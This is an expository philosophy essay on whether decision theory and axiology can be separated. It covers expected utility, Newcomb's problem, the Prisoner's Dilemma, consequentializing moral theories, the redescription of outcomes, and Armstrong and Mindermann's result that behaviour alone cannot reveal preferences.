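# Can decision theory and axiology be separated?

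## Two questions in every choice: what is worth having and how to choose

Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose, given its values and beliefs. Axiology is the theory of value, which ranks outcomes as better or worse, for one person or overall. Philosophers and economists mostly treat them as separate subjects, since someone could work out what is worth having without any view on how to choose under uncertainty, and vice versa. Some critics disagree because they hold that a person's attitude to risk is already part of what she values. Others hold that no rule for choosing has authority over her unless there are also standards for which ends she should have.

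An ordinary choice raises both questions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) gives the example of a woman who is about to go for a walk and wonders whether to carry an umbrella. If she leaves it at home, she has a very comfortable stroll if the day stays dry and a miserable wet one if it rains. If she carries it, she has a comfortable stroll in any weather, though with something in her hand. These possible results, described in as much detail as she cares about, are the outcomes of her choice.

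Which of the three is best, and by how much, is a question of value. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Value Theory* (2008), axiology is mainly about which things are good and how good they are. One of its traditional disputes is whether value lies in states of mind, such as comfort, or in objective states of the world. Another is how what is good for one person relates to what is good overall. If the household owns a single umbrella and the walker's brother has to go out too, the best outcome for her may not be the best overall. Axiologists also distinguish what is good in itself from what is good only for what it leads to, such as an umbrella.

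Ranking the outcomes does not tell the walker what to do, because the act that could give her the best of them is also the only act that could give her the worst. She needs a view on how likely rain is and a way of combining likelihoods with values. Suppose she puts the very comfortable stroll at 10, the comfortable one at 7 and the miserable one at 0, and thinks that rain has a 40% chance. Each act now comes with a prospect, a set of possible outcomes with a probability for each. The standard way to score a prospect is by its expected utility:

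EU(*a*) = Σ P(*o* if *a*) × U(*o*)

Here *a* is an act, and the sum runs over the possible outcomes *o*. P(*o* if *a*) is the probability of an outcome on the supposition that she performs the act, and U(*o*) is the outcome's utility. Leaving the umbrella scores 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6. Carrying it scores 7, so she should carry it. If the chance of rain drops to 20%, leaving it scores 8, so she should leave it. A hardier walker who gives the wet stroll a utility of 4 should leave it even at 40%, because leaving it then scores 7.6. Changing either a belief or a value can therefore reverse the choice under the same formula. Using a different formula can also change the choice, even when beliefs and values stay the same. Someone who judges every act by its worst outcome will carry the umbrella however small the risk of rain, and philosophers have developed subtler alternatives to expected utility.

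The formula takes four inputs: the acts open to the agent, the outcomes, the probabilities and the utilities. A utility function assigns a number to each outcome to represent the agent's own preferences, and decision theorists leave it to others to ask whether those preferences are appropriate. An axiologist might think the walker silly to mind wet feet so much, but the calculation still uses her score of 0 for the miserable walk. Her score of 7 for the comfortable stroll, on a scale from 0 to 10, means that she would be indifferent between that stroll and a gamble with a 70% chance of the very comfortable one and a 30% chance of the miserable one. Lara Buchak's survey *Decision Theory* traces this idea to a theorem that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published in 1944. If a person's preferences between gambles satisfy certain conditions, then some utility function represents her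 as maximising expected utility, and her preferences determine that function except for the choice of a zero point and a unit.

Besides its inputs, the formula contains two instructions. One is the scoring rule, which turns a prospect into a single number by multiplying and adding. The word "if" expresses the other.

### Newcomb's problem

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* introduces the difficulty with a student who reasons that he should not study, because the effort is wasted whether he is going to pass the exam or fail it. His mistake is to treat his chance of passing as the same whether or not he studies. Suppose passing is worth 10 to him, the effort costs 1, and studying raises his chance of passing from 30% to 90%. Studying then scores 0.9 × 9 + 0.1 × (−1) = 8, and not studying scores 0.3 × 10 = 3.

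So the probabilities have to depend on the act. An obvious way to do this is to use conditional probabilities, such as the probability that he passes given that he studies. But a conditional probability reflects what the act is evidence for, which can differ from what the act causes. If a coin of unknown bias lands heads, another head becomes more likely, even though the first toss has no effect on the second. In most decisions this difference doesn't affect which act to choose, but in 1969 the philosopher Robert Nozick published a case in which it does. He named it Newcomb's problem after its inventor, the physicist William Newcomb.

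An agent can take both of two boxes or only the opaque one. The transparent box holds 1,000 dollars, and the opaque box holds either 1,000,000 dollars or nothing. A predictor who is right 99% of the time has already set the contents and left. She put the million in the opaque box if she predicted that the agent would take only that box, and left it empty if she predicted that the agent would take both.

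| | Predictor foresaw one box | Predictor foresaw two boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Agent takes the opaque box only | 1,000,000 | 0 |
| Agent takes both boxes | 1,001,000 | 1,000 |

An evidential decision theorist uses conditional probabilities, scoring each act by what she should expect on learning that she had performed it. Given that she takes one box, the million is there with probability 0.99, so the score is 0.99 × 1,000,000 = 990,000. Given that she takes both, the million is there with probability 0.01, so the score is 0.01 × 1,001,000 + 0.99 × 1,000 = 11,000. She therefore takes one box, since that act has the higher score.

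A causal decision theorist asks what the act would bring about. Nothing she does now can alter the contents of the box, so she gives the million the same probability, *p*, whichever act she is considering. Taking one box has an expected value of *p* × 1,000,000 dollars. Taking both has an expected value of *p* × 1,001,000 + (1 − *p*) × 1,000, which comes to *p* × 1,000,000 + 1,000. Taking both is better by 1,000 dollars whatever *p* is, so she does that. The predictor will almost certainly have predicted this, so she usually leaves with 1,000 dollars.

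Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, proposed a third way to read the "if". A functional decision theorist regards her decision as the output of a fixed mathematical function, and asks what else would be different if that function had a different output. Two working calculators will agree on 6288 + 1048, though neither affects the other. A good predictor and the agent are related in roughly the same way, because the predictor reached her prediction by modelling the agent's reasoning. So when the functional decision theorist imagines taking both boxes, she also imagines a different prediction. She scores taking one box at 990,000 and taking both at 11,000, so she takes one.

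Those are the evidential scores, but the two rules part company elsewhere. In the smoking lesion problem, which the philosopher Brian Skyrms devised, a lesion in the arteries makes people love smoking and also gives 99% of them lung cancer. People without the lesion get cancer 1% of the time, and smoking itself does no harm. The agent gains 1,000 from smoking and 1,000,000 from escaping cancer. On the simplest evidential rule she abstains, because smoking would be bad news about her arteries. On the causal rule she smokes, and on the functional rule she smokes too, since a lesion does not model anyone's reasoning and would be there or not whatever her decision function concluded. (More refined evidential theories recommend smoking, but they also recommend taking both of Newcomb's boxes.)

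Yudkowsky and Soares admit that the functional rule has a problem. A function's output is logically necessary, so supposing a different output means supposing something impossible, and they have no satisfactory account of how to reason from an impossibility. They also have no general method for finding out which facts depend on the function's output.

The payoffs are the same four sums of money for all three agents, each of whom prefers more money to less. The calculations differ in their supposition rule, the part of a decision theory that determines what else to treat as different when an agent considers an act.

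The arguments over who is right are also about how to choose, not about what the money is worth. Defenders of taking one box point out that people who do so end up richer. Causal decision theorists answer that the problem is odd and rewards irrationality, just as a predictor could reward people for always picking the option that comes first in the alphabet. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that Newcomb's predictor responds only to what the agent will do, not to how she reasons. A compromise view holds that a rational person would cultivate a disposition to take one box, although the act itself remains irrational.

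### The Prisoner's Dilemma

Newcomb's problem has the same structure as a much more familiar game, in which two players each choose, without communicating, whether to cooperate or defect. In each cell of the table below, the row player's payoff comes first.

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Player cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Player defects | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* gives the payoffs their customary names: 5 is the temptation, 3 the reward, 1 the punishment and 0 the sucker's payoff. Defecting brings 5 rather than 3 against a cooperator, and 1 rather than 0 against a defector. Defecting is therefore better whatever the other player does, yet two defectors get 1 each when they could have had 3 each by cooperating. The order of the four payoffs is enough to create the dilemma, but their sizes matter once a player weighs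 probabilities.

Suppose the players are psychological twins who know that they reason alike. David Lewis, and before him Allan Gibbard and William Harper, observed that each twin then faces a Newcomb problem, with the other twin's choice in place of the prediction. If the resemblance is perfect, an evidential decision theorist compares mutual cooperation with mutual defection, 3 against 1, and cooperates. A functional decision theorist also cooperates, because she reasons that the same function will produce both choices. A causal decision theorist assigns the same probability *q* to the other twin's cooperating, whatever she does herself. Cooperation then has an expected value of 3*q* and defection 5*q* + (1 − *q*), so defection is always better by 1 + *q*.

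The calculations assume that each player cares only about her own payoff. A player who also cared about her twin would have different utilities, and might cooperate under the causal rule too.

### The case for keeping them apart

The division between ends and means is much older than these puzzles. David Hume argued in his *Treatise of Human Nature* that a passion could be unreasonable only if it rested on a belief in something that does not exist, or if the person chose means that would not achieve her end. He thought it was not contrary to reason to prefer "the destruction of the whole world to the scratching ...". In terms of the formula, the first fault lies in the probabilities and the second in the choice of act, while for Hume the utilities themselves cannot be unreasonable.

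Donald Hubin remarks in *What's Special about Humeanism* that some form of this view seems to underlie the theories of rationality that decision theorists and game theorists use. But someone can keep the division without accepting all of Hume's position. A person who thinks it monstrous to let the world be destroyed to spare a finger a scratch can call this a very bad error about value, while agreeing that the man who makes it may be choosing his means impeccably. The division requires only that the criticism be aimed at his values rather than his reasoning about means, so it is much easier to defend than Hume's own position.

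The philosopher James Joyce stated the modern version most clearly in 1999. He wrote that rival decision theories "should not be seen as offering competing theories of value", and that they disagree instead about the epistemic perspective from which an agent should evaluate her acts. He supported this by proving that an agent can be represented as maximising expected utility if her preferences and beliefs, both taken relative to suppositions, meet certain conditions. The conditions leave open how to interpret the supposition. An evidential interpretation gives evidential decision theory, and a causal one gives causal decision theory. The two theories share what Joyce called their "core accounts of valuing".

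Yudkowsky and Soares quote both remarks with approval and extend them to their own theory, which they say differs from the causal theory only in the part that Joyce left open. When Gibbard and Harper set out the causal and evidential formulas in 1978, they computed both scores from the same assessment of how desirable each fully specified outcome would be. But they called the evidential score "value" and the causal score "utility", which could suggest that an agent has to decide which of two things to want.

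The division also explains how two people can want exactly the same things and still disagree about what to do. Someone who takes both boxes might be thought to have an unusual value, perhaps a horror of leaving money on the table. One could test this by offering her, before the predictor makes a prediction, a binding commitment to take one box. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that a causal decision theorist would eagerly accept, because a commitment made at that stage helps to cause the million to be there. She wants the million as much as anyone does. Once the prediction has been made, she takes both boxes, but her tastes need not have changed.

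This is strong evidence that utilities can be separated from the supposition rule, but it doesn't show that every other part of decision theory can be separated from value. Joyce was discussing theories that already agree on expected utility, so his theorem leaves open whether a disagreement about the scoring rule might really be a disagreement about value. Newcomb's problem stipulates that the agents have the same values, so it proves that people can agree on values and differ over choice, but not that all differences over choice are independent of values.

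### Three senses of separation

"Can the two be separated?" has at least three meanings, and people who seem to disagree about the answer are sometimes answering different questions.

Decision theory and axiology are conceptually separable if we can state each without using the other. The walker can say that a dry stroll is better than a wet one without mentioning any choice, and the formula accepts whatever utilities she enters. Whether she can also say how much better it is without a theory of choice depends on what a utility is. Buchak describes a split between those who think that an agent's preferences merely reveal her utilities and those who think that her preferences define them. On the second view, the walker's 7 means only that she is indifferent between a comfortable stroll and a particular gamble. She can still rank the outcomes, but she can't say how much better one is than another,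 in this sense of "how much", without a theory of choice between gambles.

The theories are separable in evidence if an observer can find out an agent's values and her decision rule separately. Suppose that the walker carries her umbrella on a day when everyone, including her, puts the chance of rain at 20%. With utilities of 10, 7 and 0, leaving it at home has an expected utility of 8, against 7 for carrying it, so she should have left it. Perhaps she dreads a soaking and puts the wet stroll at −10, which lowers the expected utility of leaving the umbrella to 6. Or perhaps her utilities are unchanged and she chooses the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Her choice fits both explanations, and it remains an open question whether watching her for longer, or asking her, would show which is right.

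Finally, the theories are normatively independent if the right answer about value and the right answer about choice place no limits on each other. Christine Korsgaard rejects this independence in *The Normativity of Instrumental Reason*. She argues that people are required to take the means to their ends only if some norms direct them to adopt certain ends. If she is right, the authority of decision theory depends on a theory of ends.

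Pressure can also come from a particular moral view. Suppose that no quantity of other goods can outweigh the wrong of killing an innocent person. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that if an agent ranks acts accordingly, even a tiny chance of killing someone would swamp every other consideration. Very many acts carry such a chance, including driving to see a friend. So a belief about value forces anyone who holds it and still wants to drive to look for another way of handling risk.

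Someone can deny separability in one of these senses without denying it in the others. An observer who cannot tell dread from caution in the walker has no reason to think that they are the same thing. Korsgaard can grant that ends and means are different topics, and that psychologists could investigate them separately, without weakening her argument. A theorist who defines utility by preference may reject conceptual separability and still be as tolerant as Hume about ends, accepting any utility function as long as the preferences behind it are consistent.

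## Describing outcomes, and what choices can reveal

Someone who carries an umbrella when rain is unlikely may strongly dislike getting wet, or she may judge every act by its worst outcome. She may also value something that the list of outcomes left out, such as her brother seeing her use the umbrella he gave her. An observer who can freely add such details can explain almost any pattern of choice by the agent's values, without ever having to conclude that she follows an unusual decision rule.

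The economist Amartya Sen gave the example of a polite guest who thinks it greedy to take the largest slice of cake on the plate. Offered a small and a medium slice, he takes the small one. When the host adds a large slice, he takes the medium one. No ranking of the slices fits both choices, because the first requires small to rank above medium and the second requires the reverse. This violates contraction consistency, which requires someone who picks an option from a menu to still pick it when other options are removed. In another version, the guest takes an apple when the bowl holds two, but not when it holds only one.

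If he cares about manners as well as cake, nothing is wrong with his choices. Suppose the slices are worth 1, 2 and 3 to him, and taking the largest on the plate subtracts 5 from that value. From the short menu he would get 1 for the small slice and 2 − 5 = −3 for the medium one, so he takes the small slice. From the long menu he would get 1, 2 and 3 − 5 = −2, so he takes the medium slice. Eating a medium slice and leaving a larger one for somebody else is a different outcome from eating a medium slice that was the largest available. Sen (1997), in *Maximization and the Act of Choice*, calls this process significance, meaning that a person's preferences may depend on how a choice comes about, including who makes it. For example, the guest might happily eat the largest slice if his host put it on his plate.

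The same pattern can have other causes. In a 1957 example from Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa, a diner orders chicken when the menu offers only chicken and steak, but orders steak when the menu also lists frogs' legs. He doesn't care about the menu itself, but frogs' legs suggest a capable chef, whom he would trust with a steak. The longer menu therefore changes his beliefs rather than his values. Someone else might take the second-largest slice of cake only because his parents drilled the rule into him, even though he doesn't mind greed.

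An observer who wants to explain everything by values can still account for all these people. Let each outcome be a pair, made up of an option *x* and the menu *M* from which the agent takes it, and set

U(*x*, *M*) = 1 if the agent takes *x* from *M*, and 0 otherwise.

Whatever the guest now chooses maximises her utility. But the observer can write down her utility function only after seeing her choices, so it can't be used to predict them. Assuming that she cares about manners is more informative, because someone who leaves the largest slice of cake will probably also leave the last apple.

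### Moral rules as rankings of outcomes

Moral philosophers use a similar technique called consequentializing. Consequentialists hold that an act is right if no available alternative has a better outcome. Many moral theories seem to deny this, for example by forbidding lies even when a lie would do good. In a 1993 passage quoted in Brown's *Consequentialize This* (2011), James Dreier described a general recipe for translating such theories into consequentialist terms, which is to build the features of an act that the theory treats as relevant into the act's consequences. On this recipe, as *Consequentializing and Its Consequences* puts it, an absolute ban on lying becomes roughly the view that each agent should assign infinite disvalue to her own lies.

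The words "her own" are essential. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentializing* discusses a case in which the mafia will kill five strangers unless you kill a sixth. Many people think you should refuse. If killings are bad whoever commits them, five are worse than one, and the ranking favours killing the sixth stranger. To conclude that you should refuse, the translator needs a ranking that differs from person to person, in which you put the world where you kill one person below the world where somebody else kills five.

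Portmore argued in *Consequentializing moral theories* (2007) that the recipe works for any plausible moral theory. Dreier (2011) went further and claimed that a theory and its translation are notational variants, like 100 degrees Celsius and 212 degrees Fahrenheit. If he is right, there is no fact about whether a person who refuses to kill is following a rule or acting on an unusual ranking of outcomes.

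Critics reply that the two versions give different explanations. E. F. Carritt and W. D. Ross held that if a wrong act is bad, it is bad because it is wrong, so a translator who derives the wrongness from the badness reverses the order of explanation. Christopher Howard objects that the reason not to kill the sixth stranger lies in the value of that person, whereas in the translated theory it lies in the agent's preference not to be a killer herself. Defenders answer that this preference could derive from the respect she owes the stranger. The dispute is about what justifies the verdicts, so it remains open even when both sides agree on all of them.

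Translation also works in other directions. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, someone could turn utilitarianism into a Kantian theory by stipulating that an act shows proper respect for humanity exactly when it maximises pleasure. So the existence of a translation shows only that a list of verdicts doesn't settle which parts of a theory are values and which are rules. It gives no reason to think that values are more basic than rules.

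Brown denies that every theory has a translation. He treats a theory of the good as a single ranking of complete possible worlds, and proves that a moral theory fits such a ranking only if it meets three conditions. It must give every agent the same verdict on the same set of worlds, which a ban on killing people oneself does not do. It must permit at least one act in every situation, which rules out absolute prohibitions that can conflict with each other. And if it permits one world and forbids another when both are available, it must forbid the second whenever the first is available.

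The last condition excludes theories on which an act only has to be good enough. For example, a theory might say that an act is right if it produces at least 80% as much well-being as the best available act. When the available totals are 80, 100 and 120, the threshold is 96, so 100 is right and 80 is wrong. If 120 is replaced with 60, the threshold falls to 80, so 80 becomes right even though 100 is still available. *The Consequentializing Argument Against...Consequentializing?* (2022) makes the broader claim that the technique fails even for standard theories such as Kantian ethics and Aristotelian virtue ethics.

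These limits matter less to a decision theorist than to a moral philosopher. Decision theorists let each agent have her own utilities, so they can ignore the demand for a single ranking that everyone shares. They can also avoid the condition about which worlds a theory permits by describing outcomes in the way that accommodated the guest. If a world includes the menu from which the agent chose it, no world appears on two menus, and the condition never applies. Brown acknowledges a similar loophole in his demand for equal verdicts, which would rule nothing out if no two people could ever choose between the same worlds.

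Even a perfect translation of a moral theory into a ranking of outcomes doesn't settle how to choose under risk. A ranking is enough when the agent knows what each act will lead to, but calculating expected utility requires numbers. If lying has infinite disvalue, even a tiny chance of a lie outweighs everything else, as with the ban on killing in the previous section. A large finite disvalue avoids this, but then a big enough benefit will justify a lie. Seth Lazar consequentializes his own moral theory by translating its verdicts about cases without uncertainty into a ranking, so that he can apply decision theory to the uncertain ones.

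### Payoffs that already contain every concern

Some economists make redescription part of the definition of a payoff. The game theorist Ken Binmore distinguishes between modelling a game, which includes writing down the players' payoffs, and analysing it, which means working out what players with those payoffs will do. For him, anything that motivates a player belongs in the model. Lehtinen (2011) reports in *The Revealed-Preference Interpretation of Payoffs in Game Theory* that Binmore thinks the payoffs should include both what Sen calls sympathy, in which another person's welfare affects one's own, and what Sen calls commitment, in which one acts on a principle even though it leaves one worse off.

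If the payoffs in the previous section's Prisoner's Dilemma are dollars, a player who values a dollar for the other person as much as a dollar for herself has a utility of 3 + 3 = 6 for mutual cooperation, 1 + 1 = 2 for mutual defection and 5 + 0 = 5 when only one player cooperates. She does better by cooperating whatever the other player does. On Binmore's view, she is therefore not playing a Prisoner's Dilemma, even though the dollar payoffs are the same.

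Tilley notes in *Prisoners' Dilemmas and Reciprocal Altruists* that several authors have shown that altruists can face a prisoner's dilemma too. A reader commenting on Yudkowsky's essay *The True Prisoner's Dilemma* gave an example in which each player cares half as much about the other as about herself. Both get 3 if they cooperate and 1 if they defect, but now a lone defector gains 10 and a lone cooperator loses 5. Adding half of the other's payoff to one's own gives 4.5 for mutual cooperation, 1.5 for mutual defection, 10 − 2.5 = 7.5 for the lone defector and −5 + 5 = 0 for the lone cooperator. These are the payoffs of the original dilemma multiplied by 1.5.

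Yudkowsky complained that the usual story about two prisoners requires readers to pretend to be selfish. Most people would care about a partner in jail, so they picture a game with different payoffs from the ones in the table. In his alternative, humanity needs a substance to cure four billion dying people, and the other player cares only about making paperclips. Mutual cooperation saves two billion people and makes two paperclips, and mutual defection saves one billion and makes one. If only the humans defect, they save three billion and the other player makes no paperclips. If only the humans cooperate, they save nobody and the other player makes three paperclips. A humane player has no reason to care about the paperclips, so her concern for others now gives her a reason to defect.

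So far Binmore's rule is sensible bookkeeping, and Lehtinen accepts it. But Binmore also holds that choices define payoffs. Suppose Adam and Eve are the two players. To find Adam's payoffs, Binmore asks what Adam would do if he knew that Eve had cooperated. If Adam would defect, Binmore assigns the larger payoff to defecting. He then repeats the question for the case where Eve has defected. On this view, Adam doesn't defect because defection has the higher payoff; defection has the higher payoff because he would choose it. Binmore adds that if Adam is consistent and would defect whichever choice he knew Eve had made, he will also defect when he doesn't know her choice, so anyone who cooperates was not in a Prisoner's Dilemma.

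Lehtinen objects that choices made in a game can't define that game's payoffs. A player chooses between two strategies, not between outcomes such as mutual cooperation and mutual defection, so her choice doesn't reveal most of her ranking of the outcomes. Binmore asks what Adam would do if he knew Eve's choice, but that is a different situation, in which Adam decides alone. Hausman (2015) makes a related point in *Taking the Prisoner's Dilemma seriously*. The payoffs imply that each player would rather the other cooperated, but her own choice couldn't reveal this preference because she doesn't control what the other player does. Hausman agrees with Binmore that payoffs should reflect everything a player cares about. But he thinks preferences are mental states that combine with beliefs to explain choices, so behaviour cannot define them.

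Sen gives another reason to doubt that choices define preferences. People often have to choose before they have finished judging their options. Someone who must accept one of two jobs today will accept one even if she hasn't managed to compare them, so her choice doesn't show that she ranks that job above the other.

Binmore also assumes a particular rule for choosing when he infers what Adam will do without knowing the other player's choice from what Adam would do if he knew it. The evidential decision theorist who cooperates with her psychological twin follows a different rule. If she learned what the twin had done, she would defect in either case, because her own choice would no longer be evidence about the twin's. Her answers to Binmore's questions would therefore give her the payoffs of a Prisoner's Dilemma, yet she cooperates. Binmore would call her inconsistent, but causal and evidential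 decision theorists disagree about whether she is.

Her case also shows that choices can provide evidence about a supposition rule, as long as the observer keeps the description of the outcomes fixed. An observer who is allowed to redescribe the outcomes could always say instead that she has a taste for cooperating in ignorance.

### Which differences may count

Suppose someone picks tea over coffee, coffee over cocoa, and cocoa over tea. Expected utility theory requires transitive preferences, so he seems to have violated one of its axioms. But a defender of the theory can count each drink as two outcomes, such as tea when coffee was the alternative and tea when cocoa was the alternative. Each of the six resulting outcomes appears in only one choice, so the preferences no longer form a cycle. The philosopher John Broome argued that if theorists can split outcomes without limit, the axioms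 are empty, because no pattern of choice could violate them. Decision theory therefore needs a rule about which differences between outcomes may matter.

Buchak (2009), in her review of José Luis Bermúdez's *Decision Theory and Rationality*, describes Broome's rule that two outcomes count as different only if they differ in a way that could make it rational to prefer one to the other. The guest's outcomes meet this condition because it is reasonable to mind being greedy. The outcomes for the man choosing drinks do not, unless he can find something about turning down coffee that makes a cup of tea better or worse. To apply the rule, a theorist has to decide which preferences are reasonable, and this is a judgement about value.

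Followers of Hume cannot accept such a rule, since they think no preference is unreasonable in itself. They could instead count whatever differences the agent actually cares about. If the man sincerely says he does not care which drink he turned down, he has violated the axioms. This version does not judge his concerns, but it requires evidence about them apart from the disputed choices. It also excuses anyone who does care about having turned down coffee, however odd that may seem. Broome is right that the axioms need some limit on redescription, but the limit has to be evaluative only if decision theorists want to criticise people for concerns they really have.

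Theorists often respond to an apparent inconsistency by attributing a further desire to the person. Wolfgang Schwarz's textbook chapter *Separability* considers someone who likes a glass of wine now and then but not every day, so that the appeal of wine today depends on whether she had some yesterday. Schwarz suggests that in such cases the list of her basic desires is probably incomplete. Defenders of expected utility have responded similarly to the gambles of the economist Maurice Allais, by including disappointment in the outcomes. This response is plausible for wine, but a theorist who always used it would never find anyone inconsistent.

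Theorists sometimes want to distinguish fewer outcomes than the people choosing do. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease that threatens 600 lives. When one programme was described as saving 200 people for certain and the other as having a one-third chance of saving all 600, people tended to prefer the certain one. When the same programmes were described as a certain loss of 400 lives and a two-thirds chance of losing all 600, people tended to prefer the gamble. A theorist has to treat "200 saved" and "400 lost" as different outcomes for the people choosing in order to explain these choices, but as the same outcome in order to criticise them.

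Bermúdez generalizes from conflicts of this kind. Theorists use decision theory to guide, assess and explain choices, and he argues that no single notion of utility can serve even two of these purposes. If utility only records what the agent chooses, she can use it to make her preferences consistent, but it cannot explain her choices or show how she should choose in a new situation. If utility measures how good the outcomes really are, it can be used to assess new choices, but it cannot guide her or explain what she does, because she has access to what is good only through her own beliefs. He then argues that the three purposes depend on each other, so decision theory can serve none of them.

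Buchak finds the first conclusion largely convincing but doubts the second. Bermúdez says that decision theory has authority over an agent only because it guides her deliberation. But he also says that assessing her includes judging how she described her problem, and on his account she cannot use the theory to deliberate about that. Buchak thinks he must give up one of these claims. She is inclined to accept that we can use a theory to assess people even if it cannot guide them. The alternative is to assess only what the agent does with the facts available to her, and to treat a badly described problem as a fault other than irrationality.

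The alternative fits the division between value and choice rather well. In an example by Frederic Schick, a surgeon assigns one utility to "the patient lives" and another to "the murderer lives", although the patient is the murderer. A critic could say that the surgeon overlooks what matters in an operating theatre and still accept that he reasons correctly from his utilities.

### A desire about expected utility itself

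Putting no limit on how outcomes are described causes a different problem when an outcome includes a fact about the decision theory. Schwarz, in *A desire that thwarts decision theory*, imagines someone who likes apples but has a stronger desire not to maximise expected utility. She has to choose between an apple, worth 1 to her, and a banana, worth 0, while not maximising expected utility is worth 2.

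If only the apple maximises expected utility, it scores 1 and the banana scores 2, which is a contradiction. If only the banana does, it scores 0 and the apple scores 1 + 2 = 3, which is also a contradiction. If they tie, neither satisfies her stronger desire not to maximise expected utility, so the apple scores 1 and the banana scores 0, which contradicts the tie. Schwarz concludes that at least one option has no well-defined expected utility. If she instead wants to maximise expected utility, either option can consistently be the maximising one. With the same numbers, the apple scores 3 to the banana's 0 if the apple maximises, and the banana scores 2 to the apple's 1 if the banana does.

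This result concerns the theories themselves, not only what an observer can find out. The formula is supposed to derive a verdict from utilities, but here the utilities depend on the verdict. A theorist can exclude such desires, which limits what an agent may value, or accept that the formula sometimes gives no answer. Either way, expected utility theory cannot accommodate every possible desire. But this problem arises only for people who care about what the theory itself recommends. It gives no reason to think that decision theory restricts desires about anything else, such as rain, cake or other people.

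### Inferring values from behaviour

Even if the outcomes have a fixed description, choices may not reveal what a person wants. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved a strong version of this claim. They were interested in machines that learn people's goals by watching them. They describe a person by a reward function *R* and a planner *p*. The reward function assigns a number to each act in each situation. The planner, which includes all her skill, biases and mistakes, turns a reward function into a policy, which specifies an act for every situation. A planner and reward function fit the person if *p*(*R*) is the policy she actually follows.

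For any policy and any reward function whatever, some planner connects the two. The proof takes one line, because the planner can ignore the reward and always produce that policy. Applied to a walker who carries an umbrella whenever rain is likely, the result allows explanations like these:

| How she plans | What she values | Why she carries the umbrella |
|---|---|---|
| She picks the act with the highest reward | Staying dry (R) | It gives her the most of what she values |
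| She picks the act with the lowest reward | Getting wet (−R) | It gives her the least of what she values |
| She follows a fixed list of acts | Nothing (a reward of 0 for everything) | It is on the list |

Watching her for longer wouldn't tell us which of the three explanations is right. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows what she would do in every situation, and all three fit that behavior. The explanations differ much more than two utility functions that differ only in their zero point and unit. A friend who accepted the first explanation would lend her an umbrella, but a friend who accepted the second would hide it.

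Preferring the simplest explanation of a person's behaviour doesn't settle what she wants. Armstrong and Mindermann treat an explanation as a planner paired with a reward, and measure its simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes both. Given the simplest pair that fits her behaviour, a few extra instructions are enough to work out her policy, and a few more define a reward of 1 for each act in the policy and 0 for every other act. This is the same device as the function that gives the guest a utility of 1 for whatever he takes. Together with a planner that picks the highest immediate reward, it fits her behaviour perfectly and is almost as simple as the simplest pair. The same is true of a planner that always produces her policy, paired with a reward of zero. Negating both the planner and the reward in the true pair adds only two minus signs, so simplicity can't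 distinguish someone who wants to stay dry from someone who wants to get wet and always fails.

The paper acknowledges a gap in its proof. The length of a program depends on the programming language, and someone could design a language in which the true explanation is the shortest. The result holds for languages that can express these few operations briefly, as ordinary ones can. The paper also argues, without proving it, that the true explanation is more complex than the empty ones, because it has to specify every bias. For instance, looking at the last digits of their social security numbers changes how much people will pay for goods, and the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full description of a shopper's planner would have to include details like these.

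Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an observer needs assumptions about rewards or planners that behaviour can't supply. Researchers who have tried to infer people's goals make such assumptions. Owain Evans and colleagues inferred preferences together with particular biases, such as a tendency to plan only a short way ahead, by specifying in advance which biases to look for. A 2019 attempt that Armstrong and Mindermann call promising starts by assuming that a person usually chooses better acts over worse ones, then adjusts its model of her planning to fit her systematic errors. Assuming that people are roughly competent rules out the walker who always picks what she values least.

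### Probabilities and stakes

Beliefs create a similar ambiguity, even if an observer is certain that the agent maximises expected utility. The formula multiplies each probability by a utility, and choices between acts depend only on these products.

Suppose the walker is indifferent between winning ten dollars if it rains and winning ten dollars if it stays dry. She may think the probability of rain is 1/2 and value the money equally in either case. Or she may think the probability is 1/3 and value the money twice as much on a wet day, when she would need a taxi. On the second account, the bet on rain scores 1/3 × 2 = 2/3 and the bet on dry weather scores 2/3 × 1 = 2/3. If every gain and loss counts double in the rain on this account, each bet's score is 4/3 of its score on the first, so both accounts rank all her bets on the weather in the same order.

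Theorists usually solve this by assuming that a prize is worth the same in every state. If it isn't, they can describe the outcomes more finely and treat ten dollars in the rain and ten dollars on a dry day as different prizes. But no bet can pay out ten dollars in the rain on a dry day, so a person's bets on the weather never show how she compares the two prizes, and the theorists lose the evidence they needed.

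The observer could improve the bet by offering to pay the ten dollars next month, when today's weather will no longer matter to her. If she thinks rain has a probability of 1/2, she should still be indifferent, and if she thinks it has a probability of 1/3, she should prefer the bet on dry weather. This test also assumes something about her values, namely that today's rain won't affect what money is worth to her next month, but few people would dispute that.

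### Evidence other than choices

These results show that choices alone cannot separate an agent's values from her beliefs and her way of choosing, but not that the three are the same. Armstrong and Mindermann define planners and rewards separately before proving that behaviour can't identify them, and there would be nothing to identify if the distinction made no sense.

The results are more damaging to theorists who define utility by choice. If a person's utilities only summarise her choices, and every reward function fits those choices, then she has no definite utilities until somebody stipulates how she plans. Economists normally stipulate that she maximises expected utility, so utility defined this way depends on a theory of choice. Hausman's view avoids the problem because he regards choices as evidence of preferences, and there can be other evidence too.

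An observer could ask the walker why she took the umbrella, see whether she is miserable when she gets soaked, or point out a mistake in her reasoning and see whether she changes her mind. He could ask the guest whether he was being polite or just likes small slices. But words and grimaces are also behaviour, so the theorem applies to them too, and a lover of rain with a suitable planner would complain about it convincingly. The observer therefore has to assume that people usually mean what they say. This is an ordinary hypothesis about psychology, and he can adopt it without deciding what is worth wanting or which decision theory is correct.

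It is harder to decide whether a habit is a mistake or a preference. A shopper who learns that her social security number affected what she paid for chocolate will probably call it a mistake, which is good evidence that it was one. But people's judgments about their own choices are not always stable. Paul Slovic and Tversky found in 1974 that people disagreed about the rational answer to Allais's gambles, and that some changed their minds after hearing an argument for one side. Howard Schuman and Jacob Ludwig reported in 1983 that the order of the questions affects how people describe their own values. An observer who relies on what people say about themselves must therefore decide which of their answers to believe.

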